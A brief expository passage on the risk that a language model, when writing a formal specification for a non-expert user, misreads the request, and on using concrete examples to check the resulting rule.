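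A language model can write the specification for a user who doesn't know the notation, but this brings back the risk of misreading. Given "send Ana's report to Ben", the model may write a precise rule that requires Ben's report to go to Ana, and software will then enforce that rule. The user has to check the rule, which is difficult for someone who needed help to write it. Examples are easier to check. If a user sees that a blank picture satisfies the rule, they can tell that a condition is missing even if they can't read the notation.
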